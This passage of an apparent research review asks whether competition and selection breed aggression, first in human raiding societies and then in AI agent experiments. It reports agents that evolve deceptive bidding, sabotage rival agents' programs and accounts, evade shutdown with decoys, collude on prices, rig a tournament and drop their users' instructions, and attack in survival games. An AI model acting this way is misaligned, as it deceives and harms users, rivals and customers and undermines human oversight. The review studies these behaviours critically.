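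The delay probably comes from the rules about livestock. A Nyangatom marriage eventually requires a payment of more than 30 cattle, but in 67% of 36 raids the raiders gave all the captured animals to male relatives on their father's side. These gifts gave the raiders a claim on their relatives' herds, which could help them pay for another wife years later.

Other explanations are possible. The most active young raiders had fathers with more wives, perhaps because the sons' raids paid for those marriages, or because wealthy families produced more raiders. Elders may also be more likely to remember a man as a great raider if he has a large family, and raiders who died young were not counted. If Glowacki and Wrangham are right about livestock, the benefit depends on a custom that could change within a generation, and a raider's sons may inherit his cattle without inheriting his temperament.

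None of these studies measured whether sons resembled their fathers. Twin studies, mostly in wealthy countries, attribute roughly half of the differences in aggressive behavior to genetic differences, so some inheritance is likely, but everyday aggression in a modern city is not the same as willingness to join a raid. *Androgen Receptor Gene Polymorphism, Aggression, and Reproduction in Tanzanian Foragers and Pastoralists* tests for a more direct link between a gene, aggression and number of children among the Hadza and the Datoga. Its evidence is limited because the men reported both their own aggressiveness and their number of children. Many Datoga women said they would avoid marrying tall, large men, who might be dangerously violent, so women's choices could also select against aggression.

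### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

War might favor traits that put warriors at a disadvantage but help their groups win. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles explored this possibility in *The coevolution of parochial altruism and war* (2007). In their model, each agent is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists give up some of their own gains to help their group. Parochial agents are hostile to outsiders and lose the benefits of dealing with them peacefully.

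Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists do worse than selfish members of their group, who receive help without giving any. Selfish parochial agents miss out on peaceful exchange and leave the fighting to others. Only agents with both traits, called parochial altruists, fight for their group.

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, start with 20 groups of 26 agents, all tolerant and selfish. When two groups interact:

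- The interaction is hostile with probability 1 − *t*₁*t*₂, where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shares of tolerant agents in the two groups.
- A hostile interaction becomes a war with probability *D*, the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists.
- The group with the larger share wins with probability ½ + *D*/2. Otherwise the war is a draw.
- Each parochial altruist on either side has some chance of dying in the war.

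Suppose parochial altruists make up 50% of one group and 20% of another, and everyone else is tolerant. When the two groups interact, the interaction is hostile 60% of the time, and 30% of hostile interactions lead to war, so the chance of war is 18%. The group with more fighters wins 65% of the wars and draws the rest. Parochial altruists risk their lives for neighbors who stay at home, but they can still spread if their groups gain enough from winning.

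An account of the simulations by Bowles, quoted on MindBlog (2008), describes two typical outcomes after thousands of generations. Populations were either mostly tolerant and selfish, with little war, or mostly parochial and altruistic, with frequent and deadly war. They occasionally switched from one state to the other. In the model, then, competing groups don't always become warlike, even over very long periods.

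The result depends heavily on the rule that only altruists fight. Real raiders often profit personally, so many may take part without any altruism toward their group. The model also assumes that agents inherit their types, so it can show how inherited hostility might spread but not that humans ever had it. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio (2021), in *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality*, add that such models need intense competition between groups whose members are similar to one another but different from members of other groups. Punishing people who fail to cooperate could keep a group's members similar, but marriage between groups would make the groups more alike. The evidence about war in the Pleistocene is disputed, so it is unclear how intense the competition was.

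Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now consider the genetic version of the model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, could still be right. To test the cultural version, the researchers measured altruism by asking people to divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. They measured parochialism separately, by asking people to divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider.

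Their results only partly fit the model. Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, altruism and parochialism each helped predict how much people would pay to benefit their own side while harming the other. But the more altruistic fans tended to be less parochial (a correlation of 0.46 between altruism and favorable treatment of outsiders), and German students showed the same pattern. This fits poorly with a model in which altruism and hostility flourish together. Parochialism also varied with the outside group, so someone could dislike one rival group and be fair to another. Choi and Bowles's model does not allow for this because it treats hostility toward outsiders as fixed.

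### Hot tempers and planned attacks

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), Richard Wrangham gives a different account of how human aggression evolved. He distinguishes reactive aggression, an angry response to an immediate threat or insult, from planned aggression, such as a dawn raid on a village, in which the attacker deliberately pursues a goal. He argues that humans are much less prone than chimpanzees to the reactive kind but very capable of the planned kind.

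The Yanomamö show why the distinction matters. Their quarrels can escalate from shouting matches to chest-pounding duels and club fights, but even these usually kill nobody. Raids are meant to kill, but raiders may have to walk four or five days to reach their victims, long enough for tempers to cool. Chagnon reports that many raiding parties turn back, sometimes because a man has dreamed of disaster. Some men who dropped out, claiming to be sick or to have stepped on a thorn, privately admitted to him that they were frightened.

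Wrangham proposes that humans domesticated themselves, which would explain why they have relatively little reactive aggression. Once language let people conspire, several men could kill a violent bully at little risk to themselves. If hot tempers were partly heritable, such executions would have made people calmer over many generations, much as breeding made dogs meek. Humans also have smaller brow ridges and more lightly built faces than their ancestors, which Wrangham compares to the differences between domestic animals and their wild relatives.

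In the best-known experiment on domestication, Soviet researchers began breeding the tamest silver foxes in the 1950s. The foxes became friendly within a few decades, and some had floppy ears or white patches. The experiment is good evidence that selection can quickly make animals tamer. But in 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that the foxes came from fur farms where some of these traits had already appeared. This weakens the evidence that selection against aggression also changes an animal's appearance, and that light faces are a sign of tameness.

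It is also unclear whether people executed bullies often enough for Wrangham's explanation to work. Fry and Söderberg found only three executions within groups among 148 lethal events in mobile forager societies. But even weak selection can have a large effect over many generations. If an inherited tendency to lash out reduced a man's number of descendants by 1%, the ratio of men with this tendency to men without it would halve in about 69 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. Equally weak selection in favor of aggression would have just as large an effect, so this calculation shows only that Wrangham's explanation is possible.

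War may also have killed some of the most aggressive men. Ferguson quotes Kopenawa, who recalls that two sides made peace after their most aggressive warriors had died. The survivors said they were tired of mourning and wanted to fetch water without fear of arrows, and they began to trade.

Self-domestication would not necessarily have made humans peaceful toward outsiders. Killing a bully takes planning, secrecy and trust among the killers, and so does ambushing a neighboring village. Groups that got better at executions could therefore have become calmer among themselves and more dangerous to their neighbors.

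### What apes can add

Chimpanzees provide some evidence that lethal raids can benefit the attackers' group. At Ngogo in Uganda, chimpanzees killed members of neighboring groups and expanded their territory. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* reports that females in the group then had more infants and that more of the infants survived. Extra food from the new territory probably helped, and there were fewer hostile neighbors to kill the infants. But these benefits were shared widely within the group, so they do not show that the most aggressive males fathered more offspring than other males.

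Humans are as closely related to bonobos as to chimpanzees, and bonobos often groom, mate and sometimes share food with members of other groups. But in a study Glowacki cites of 92 encounters between groups at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 34% involved physical aggression and 15% left at least one bonobo injured. At another site, LuiKotale, 47% of encounters included large-scale attacks by coalitions. Bonobos are therefore poor evidence that our common ancestor was peaceful, and chimpanzee behavior alone is not enough to conclude that it raided its neighbors.

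### An evolved disposition or a flexible capacity

The evidence gives some support to the idea that people evolved a tendency to attack when the odds are good and the rewards are worthwhile. Low-risk attacks occur in many unrelated societies and among chimpanzees. But evolution need not have shaped a tendency specifically for war. People who can plan a hunt, keep a secret and rely on their companions already have most of what they need for a raid. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions foraging and shared child care as rival explanations for human cooperation, and abilities that evolved for either could later have served in war.

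A general urge to attack outsiders has much less support. Some warriors benefited from war and others did not, and no study has shown that war made later generations more aggressive. Segovia-Cuéllar and Del Savio also warn against treating evolved tendencies as fixed, because people develop them in societies whose norms and institutions encourage some behaviors and discourage others.

Human history is therefore weak evidence that competition will give AI agents an aggressive temperament. It is better evidence that capable agents without that temperament may still attack when they expect to gain, and may stop when their situation changes. In 1987, a young Yanomamö man told Chagnon that he had discovered police and laws while training as a nurse in the territorial capital. Many of his relatives had killed or died in revenge attacks, and he wanted nothing to do with raiding. He had asked the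 governor for police and laws for his own people, so that they could stop fighting and living in fear.

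## What happens when AI agents are put under selection

Researchers can run something close to an evolution experiment on AI agents, which nobody can do with humans to find out whether war made them more aggressive. They can copy an agent, vary its instructions, discard the versions that do badly and measure how the population changes.

### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong.

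In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for mistakes but 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of its prompt for a replacement agent. Prompts therefore varied, were passed to successors and spread at different rates, which meets Lewontin's three conditions.

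The agents had no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy, no memory, and no feedback. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either, so any adaptation had to come from which prompts survived.

The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition that had no payments. The table shows average results in the first and last rounds.

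| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Selection was harsh at first. When mistakes were fined, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. An agent with the starting accuracy of 37% would lose about 215 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round. The average agent in the token market initially lost money almost as fast. By the end it was still losing 60 units a round, so that population would probably have kept changing if the experiment had continued.

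The surviving prompts show how the agents adapted. Where agents were fined for mistakes, their prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. Where tokens cost money, one prompt began "You are a silent calculator" and another included the line "Silence is mandatory." In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

Claude might have tended to write certain kinds of prompts whether or not they succeeded, so the neutral condition serves as a check. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that up to half of the improvement in the market with fines might have happened without selection. The collapse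 in the token market is stronger evidence of selection's effect, because selection moved accuracy in the opposite direction there.

### Correlated traits

Accuracy fell sharply in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor penalized it. Language models do better at hard arithmetic when they write out the steps, so an agent that doesn't write them out saves money but makes more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82.

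Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. They change together under selection because they share an underlying cause. In the token market, the agents that left successors were the ones that wrote little, and they were usually wrong. In Price equation terms, accuracy and number of successors therefore had a negative covariance, even though no payment depended on accuracy.

Aggression could spread in the same way if, for example, the instructions that make an agent persistent also make it more willing to push rivals aside. Selection for reliability would instead reduce aggression if the most reliable agents are also the most restrained. The experiment shows that selection can quickly change a population of language-model agents, including in ways that are not directly rewarded. But Pilgrim and colleagues measured only accuracy and token use, and their agents could not communicate,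 trade or attack one another, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether selection would increase or reduce aggression.

It is also a case of breeder selection, because the researchers set the payments and their program controlled the copying. Most customers would soon stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong 90% of the time. But Pilgrim and colleagues point out that people do not or cannot check the results of some tasks. Customers would be even less likely to notice a side effect that harmed only a competitor.

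### Agents that revise their own instructions

Agents can also change without any being removed or copied. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile describing its real abilities, costs and limitations. GPT-4o played the client, choosing a winner from the bidders' public statements alone. It also acted as an auditor that saw the private profiles and counted false claims.

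In an experiment with six models, agents reviewed a bidding session, drew a lesson from it and rewrote their own instructions once. When the original instructions did not mention deception, agents won 2% to 10% of bids before revising and 20% to 48% afterward. The share of their turns that contained deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in all six models.

The agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising, so revision increased a tendency the models already had.

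The paper describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy," meaning one that rare alternatives cannot displace once everyone uses it. A single revision cannot establish this, because it does not show what would happen if an honest agent entered a population of deceivers in which successful agents left more copies. The study also had no condition in which agents revised their instructions without competing, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the pressure to win.

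Agents guided to revise toward honesty could also do very well. Gemini, for example, won every bid after such revision. But it still made deceptive claims in about 40% of its turns, and it averaged more deceptive claims per session than after unguided revision. Ying and colleagues take the higher average as a sign that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric. By their own definition, though, it counts deceptive claims, so these agents seem to have made more deceptive claims in fewer turns.

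The experiment's conditions are unusually favorable to deception, because the client cannot check any claims and winners do not have to deliver the work. In a real market, a supplier that lied about its abilities might lose its customers. Still, the speed of the change is worrying. In Lo and Zhao's model, a population can take arbitrarily long to adapt by selection alone if the best behavior starts out rare, but agents that learn and pass on what they learn avoid this delay.

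### Training for an audience's approval

Developers can select among a model's answers as well as among agents. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people said which they preferred. The researchers trained the model to write more like the version the majority chose and discarded the other. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each version.

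The trained models usually beat the originals, but most of the gains were modest, with win rates between 50.1% and 57.5%. Harmful content, as judged by GPT-4o, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% of posts to 6.6% with one method and 5.5% with the other.

The largest increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose by 188.6%, but only from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Two comparisons in the paper's abstract are also misleading. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%, while the one that increased deception by 14% raised sales by 5.9%. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation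 and populism.

The populist campaign statements come closest to aggression. One original statement called the candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions attacked the "radical progressive left." The share of Qwen's statements with populist content rose from 26.7% to about 30%. This hostility is toward people in a political contest, and the models had no way to harm a rival agent. The study also has no neutral condition, such as training on randomly chosen versions, which would have shown how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

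Training that rewards only success might also erode restraint that a model learned earlier. *Alignment by Socialization* models an agent that counts how often people have rewarded finishing a task and how often they have rewarded obeying a rule. If people rewarded obeying the rule in 80 of 100 past conflicts between the two, the agent follows the rule 80% of the time. If later training always rewards the task, this falls to 50% after 60 more conflicts. With ten times as much earlier experience, the same decline takes 600 conflicts, though it happens sooner if the agent forgets old experience.

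### Selection for cooperation

The same selection process can favor cooperation in one model and work against it in another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested three models that developers have since replaced. In each generation, 12 agents started with 10 units each and met in pairs. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount given. All the agents would do well if all were generous, but each did better in the short run by keeping its units.

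Agents could see how their partners had recently treated others, so generosity could improve an agent's reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents replaced the rest and based their strategies on advice from the survivors. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It declined slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o and showed no reliable improvement with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Small differences at the start may have determined whether cooperation grew in the Claude runs. First-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average in the three runs where it grew, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

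Part of the difference may come from the models' own tendencies rather than selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A neutral condition could have separated these tendencies from the effect of selection.

In another version, agents could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of their partner's. Gemini agents did this in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. GPT-4o agents did it in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%, and Claude's cooperative runs improved further. This punishment is the closest thing to an attack in the experiment. By the earlier formula for spite, an agent in a group of 12 that gives up 1 unit to destroy 2 loses 0.82 units relative to the average of the others. It might still gain if it is just below the survival cutoff and its victim is just above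 it. The percentages cover all encounters in a run, so they do not show whether punishment spread from one generation to the next.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The aggressive strategies mostly refused to cooperate. In one set written by GPT-4o, aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against cooperative ones and 1.81 against one another. Cooperative strategies averaged 1.55 against aggressive ones and 3.00 against one another.

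In a large population of only aggressive and cooperative agents, where the more successful type is copied more often, aggression would spread only if more than about 78% of the agents were already aggressive. Selection can therefore preserve aggression that is already common, but cannot establish it in a mostly cooperative population. When GPT-4o criticized and rewrote its strategies before playing, the cooperative strategies had the advantage whatever the proportion of aggressive agents.

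### When agents can attack

*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hunter-gatherer world in which language-model agents can hunt, share food, reproduce, rob and fight. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, and kin-focused agents about their families. Reciprocal agents helped those who also cared about others, and universal agents helped everyone. Prompts set these types, and children inherited them without mutation.

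The table shows in how many runs at least one agent of each type was alive at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to coordinate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The universal type survived most often, in 12 of 20 runs, while the selfish type survived in only four. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as dangerous competitors, and kin-focused agents sometimes attacked selfish agents first.

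This is some evidence that selection can work against selfish agents even when they are free to use violence. But Zhou and colleagues also defined selfish agents as giving their children no care, and newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from their parents. The selfish lineages may therefore have died out from neglect rather than because aggression failed. Each type also had only two founders, so chance could have had a large effect on the result.

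Language-model agents can become more violent without any change in inherited traits. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure. When all agents survived and competed only to reproduce, none attacked. The agents were not told how to behave, so the paper attributes their conduct to what the model learned from its training data. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) also tested agents that could reproduce, but these agents could not attack, so that part of the study could not show whether violent agents would have left more offspring.

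Selection has clearly produced lethal behavior in much simpler agents. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations that grew to more than 60,000 small neural networks. The networks started with random settings and had no goal or reward. Agents that gathered enough resources could make altered copies of themselves. An attack killed every agent in the nine squares in front of the attacker, which could then eat what the victims left behind.

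Some populations evolved into skilled predators. In one set of runs, agents that could see their surroundings made about three kills for every four attacks, while blind agents made about three for every ten. But attacks made up only 1.5% of the sighted agents' actions, compared with 3.2% for blind agents. An agent choosing at random among its nine possible actions would attack about 11% of the time. Selection therefore seems to have made attacks more accurate but less frequent.

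The amount of violence also depended on how much attackers gained from it. When the researchers halved the damage from an attack, attacks became rarer and less often fatal, and populations grew. This fits the view that agents fight when they benefit from fighting, but here the response evolved through selection over generations. This was ecosystem selection in that no person chose which agents to keep, although people wrote the rules of the world. The behavior is closer to hunting than to war or spite, since the attackers were after food.

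### Relative rewards and the search for aggression

None of these experiments tests whether rewarding relative results makes agents more aggressive than rewarding absolute results. A search found no study that does, though one may exist. A direct test would let agents in two identical populations give up 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's. It would copy agents according to their own scores in one population and their lead over rivals in the other. If attacks spread only in the second population, that would support the warning by Macé and colleagues about relative performance.

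*neuralFOMO* (2025) tests whether existing models already care about relative results. It offers a model several ways to divide points between itself and another model. In some versions, the options that give the model more points also shrink its lead, so a model that cares about its lead might accept fewer points to preserve it. In the study by Willis and colleagues, strategies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which also suggests an interest in relative results. Neither study shows what rewards would produce such preferences.

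The undesirable traits that have so far increased in language models under these pressures are inaccuracy, deception, disinformation and divisive rhetoric. Generosity also declined slightly in one older model. Of these changes, only inaccuracy has emerged in an experiment that selected among whole agents and included a neutral condition. No experiment has yet found an increase in aggression toward other agents, but most could not have detected one because their agents had no way to attack.

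## What starts and ends fights between AI agents

AI agents can end up fighting even if nobody has selected them for conflict or told them to fight. Anthropic's experiment with three copies of one model, published in August 2026, shows how such fights start and how some end. The researchers designed it after seeing similar behavior in real use.

### Three agents and one program

Each copy had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could also reach a fourth machine that held the Python program. Each had to rewrite the program in a different language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none knew about the others. The researchers did 120 four-hour runs with each of several Claude models.

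Agents from every model quickly assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, wrote scripts to keep shutting them down automatically, and disabled one another's accounts. Some disguised their own programs as a rival's.

An agent can easily mistake another agent's normal work on a shared machine for an attack, because both change files and stop programs from working. If the first agent then protects its files, it really does obstruct the other, which now has a reason to respond. Within a few steps, the first agent's false belief that the other is hostile can become true.

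Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Unsettled:** the fight was still going on after four hours.

With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours.

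### How the truces came about

The agents made peace by leaving notes for one another in text files and in messages attached to code changes. They explained what they were trying to do, apologized for the sabotage, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to step in. The truces depended on the agents recognizing that the others had conflicting instructions and were not simply hostile. An agent that stops fighting once it recognizes this is more like the blocker described at the start, which interferes only because a rival is in its way, than like the retaliator.

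As in Fearon's explanation of war, the agents fought partly because they lacked information about one another. But the rivals Fearon describes have a reason to lie about their strength, whereas these agents could usually end the fight sooner by telling the truth about their instructions.

Sharing information did not settle which language the program should end up in. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents decided this with a tournament comparing the program's performance in each language. In one case the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust. It won, and the Go and TypeScript agents let it have the program. Fearon's lotteries work only if the loser accepts the result, and here the losers did. But they also abandoned their users' instructions because of a deal the agents had made among themselves. Asking a human to decide would have left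 that choice with the users.

Anthropic concludes that prosocial behavior does not simply rise with capability. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, though in some runs they undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. A more capable agent can use force sooner and more effectively, whether or not it is more willing to compromise. The researchers suspect it matters more whether a model considers how others will see the situation and react, and whether it stops to consult a human when its instructions are ambiguous. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating.

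This is a reasonable reading, but the newest model tested reached a truce in nearly every run. The models differ in training as well as capability, and comparing a handful of them cannot separate the effects of the two. The published account describes no runs in which the agents knew about one another from the start, so we cannot tell how many fights a one-sentence warning would have prevented. In each run, all the agents were copies of the same Claude model. Agents from different developers might find it harder to understand or trust one another.

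Agents can also avoid fights by working separately. In a separate test, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents rarely produced conflicting changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. Peace in Glowacki's sense requires continuing contact, so only the Sonnet 5 groups come close to it.

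### Colluding instead of fighting

Direct competitors do not always fight. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent argued in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

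An invented example shows why this pays. Three sellers each buy a product for 10 per unit, and customers buy 90 units per round from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge 15, each sells 30 units and earns 150 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 takes every customer and earns 360 in that round. If the others then cut their prices to 11 and it has to match them, each seller earns only 30 per round. After three rounds, the seller that cut its price first has earned 420, compared with 450 if it had kept charging 15.

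In the programming task, the agents could not all get what they wanted, but the sellers could all make a profit in every round, and the listings board would immediately reveal anyone who cut prices. The comparison suggests that whether agents fight depends heavily on what they are competing for, even when the agents are similar. Peace between agents can also be bad for people, since the sellers' customers paid more.

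However, repeated dealings and communication don't always sustain cooperation, because copies of one model can all turn to conflict at once. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to one another, they all chose the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Survival and scarcity

Simulations let researchers vary how hard it is for agents to survive. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a small grid and died if they ran out. Each agent could also trade, rest, train or attack another agent on the same square. The runs in the main series differed only in how much food each agent used per turn.

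| Food used per turn | Attacks | Attacks as a share of actions | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | 11.7% | 11 |
| 2 (second run) | 85 | 11.5% | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 11.7% | 12 |
| 5 | 61 | 14.6% | 29 |
| 6 | 39 | 12.7% | 16 |
| 7 | 19 | 9.5% | 8 |

Harder conditions did not clearly make the agents more aggressive. The number of attacks fell as conditions got harder, mainly because agents died sooner and took fewer actions. Trade and the share of attacks both peaked at a food cost of 5, so the same pressure may have encouraged both cooperation and violence. In an earlier series, attacks rose from 6 to 16 to 22 as the food cost rose from 0 to 1 to 2 and the number of food sites stayed the same. This gives some support to the idea that hardship causes violence.

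Agents never attacked each other in the run where they competed for mates. Eight agents could propose reproduction and eight could accept or refuse. Neighbors may have been more useful alive than dead because they might become partners. The low food requirement of 2 cannot fully explain the absence of attacks, since agents in the main series attacked 76 and 85 times with the same requirement.

But this was a single run, and it also had a smaller grid, fewer turns and new actions such as sending messages. Other runs with a food cost of 2 and the same number of food sites had from 10 to 85 attacks, so results varied widely even when food costs stayed the same. The paper describes the mating contest as one that every agent survives, but seven of its 19 agents, including those born during the run, died before the end.

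How often agents attacked under extreme scarcity depended on the model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* placed two agents side by side with very little energy and no food. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while two Claude models and three other OpenAI models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials, although this could shorten its life.

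Scarcity can also cause harm without any hostility. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven small language models competing for a resource that only one to six agents could use at a time. In each round, an agent either tried to use the resource or held back. Agents that tried gained a point if there was enough room and lost one if there was not, with the scoring reversed for those that held back. The models only predicted the next number in a series of past demand, and separate code turned each prediction into a decision.

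When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, a mix of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that flipped weighted coins. When there was more room, the learning agents did better. The coins were a demanding comparison because Johnson weighted them so that average demand equaled the space available.

Johnson also added code that sorted agents into "tribes" and compared the results to *Lord of the Flies*, the novel about stranded boys who turn on one another, although the tribes had no way to attack. When there was room for only two agents, the tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points because the agents usually split into groups of three, three and one instead of all moving together.

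When the resource had room for only one agent, the agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded 92% of the time. At least nine tenths of those wins must have come from holding back during an overload, not from taking the resource from others. Johnson's agents, like those that flooded Anthropic's job queue, show that a group can waste a scarce resource without any member trying to harm a rival.

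### Feeling threatened

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tested what agents do when they feel threatened by another group. They placed 25 agents in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. The agents' prompts and memories repeatedly stated whether they felt the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both or neither. The researchers ran each version ten times.

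Material threats had about twice the effect of symbolic ones on hostile acts (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). These acts included verbal attacks and disruption as well as violence. Symbolic threats made almost no difference when agents already felt materially threatened. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, even though the statements about threats continued.

Agents that had more friendly or neutral contact with the other group in one hour tended to commit fewer hostile acts in the next. The researchers did not assign this contact at random, so something else may explain the link. Living apart reduced hostility overall, but where one group was much larger, its members committed most of the remaining hostile acts.

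The town had no shortage or danger, so these results concern what agents do when told that they feel threatened. The results also depend on the model. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to act with hostility or showed no hostility in early tests. Those refusals are evidence that a developer's training can prevent agents from responding to a supposed threat with violence.

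### Are the agents acting out stories?

Because language models learn from human writing, an agent may attack simply since a character in its situation would do so in a story. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* says the prompt for its simulated world, the Survival Arena, contained no hints about how to behave, but the prompt began by telling each agent that it was "in a survival arena". Abdurahman and colleagues went further and told agents what they felt.

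Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises a similar objection about agents that seem loyal to one another, suggesting that the loyalty may be "statistical mimicry" of human behavior. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios he would expect models trained on human data to protect one another, because people are protective by default. Human writing can explain both why agents fight and why they help one another, so the objection needs more specific predictions before anyone can test it.

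If stories were the whole explanation, changing the wording of a scene should matter much more than changing what agents gain or lose. The evidence on wording is mixed. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested the effect of adding a sentence telling agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

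The paper suggests that GPT-4o's earlier aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. Role-play explains the drop at least as well, since the new sentence changed the kind of scene but not what an agent could gain by attacking. But the percentages are consistent with only six trials per version, and a fall from five attacks to one could be due to chance. Attacks rose with the food cost in the early Survival Arena runs, which suggests that incentives matter too, but each food cost was tested only once.

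Another prediction is that agents will be less likely to fight during dull work that does not resemble a story. Yet rewriting a program is fairly dull, and one unplanned conflict broke out over math problems. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the safety report published with the model, describes this conflict in a passage quoted in Hacker News' *System Card*. A software fault sometimes started several Mythos 5 agents in the same folder, where they had to share files and a limited allowance of requests. Many shut down the others and used disguises and decoys to try to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly thought that an automatic safety filter was stopping their programs because of words in their reasoning. This looks more like a misunderstanding about a technical problem than a scene from a war story, though the agents may have learned their methods from human writing.

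Models that learn from similar writing can still behave differently. The Claude models in the programming experiment presumably learned from much of the same human writing, yet the older ones mostly failed to make peace and Mythos 5 nearly always did. Later training can make a large difference. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between retail businesses. Anthropic attributed this to business training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

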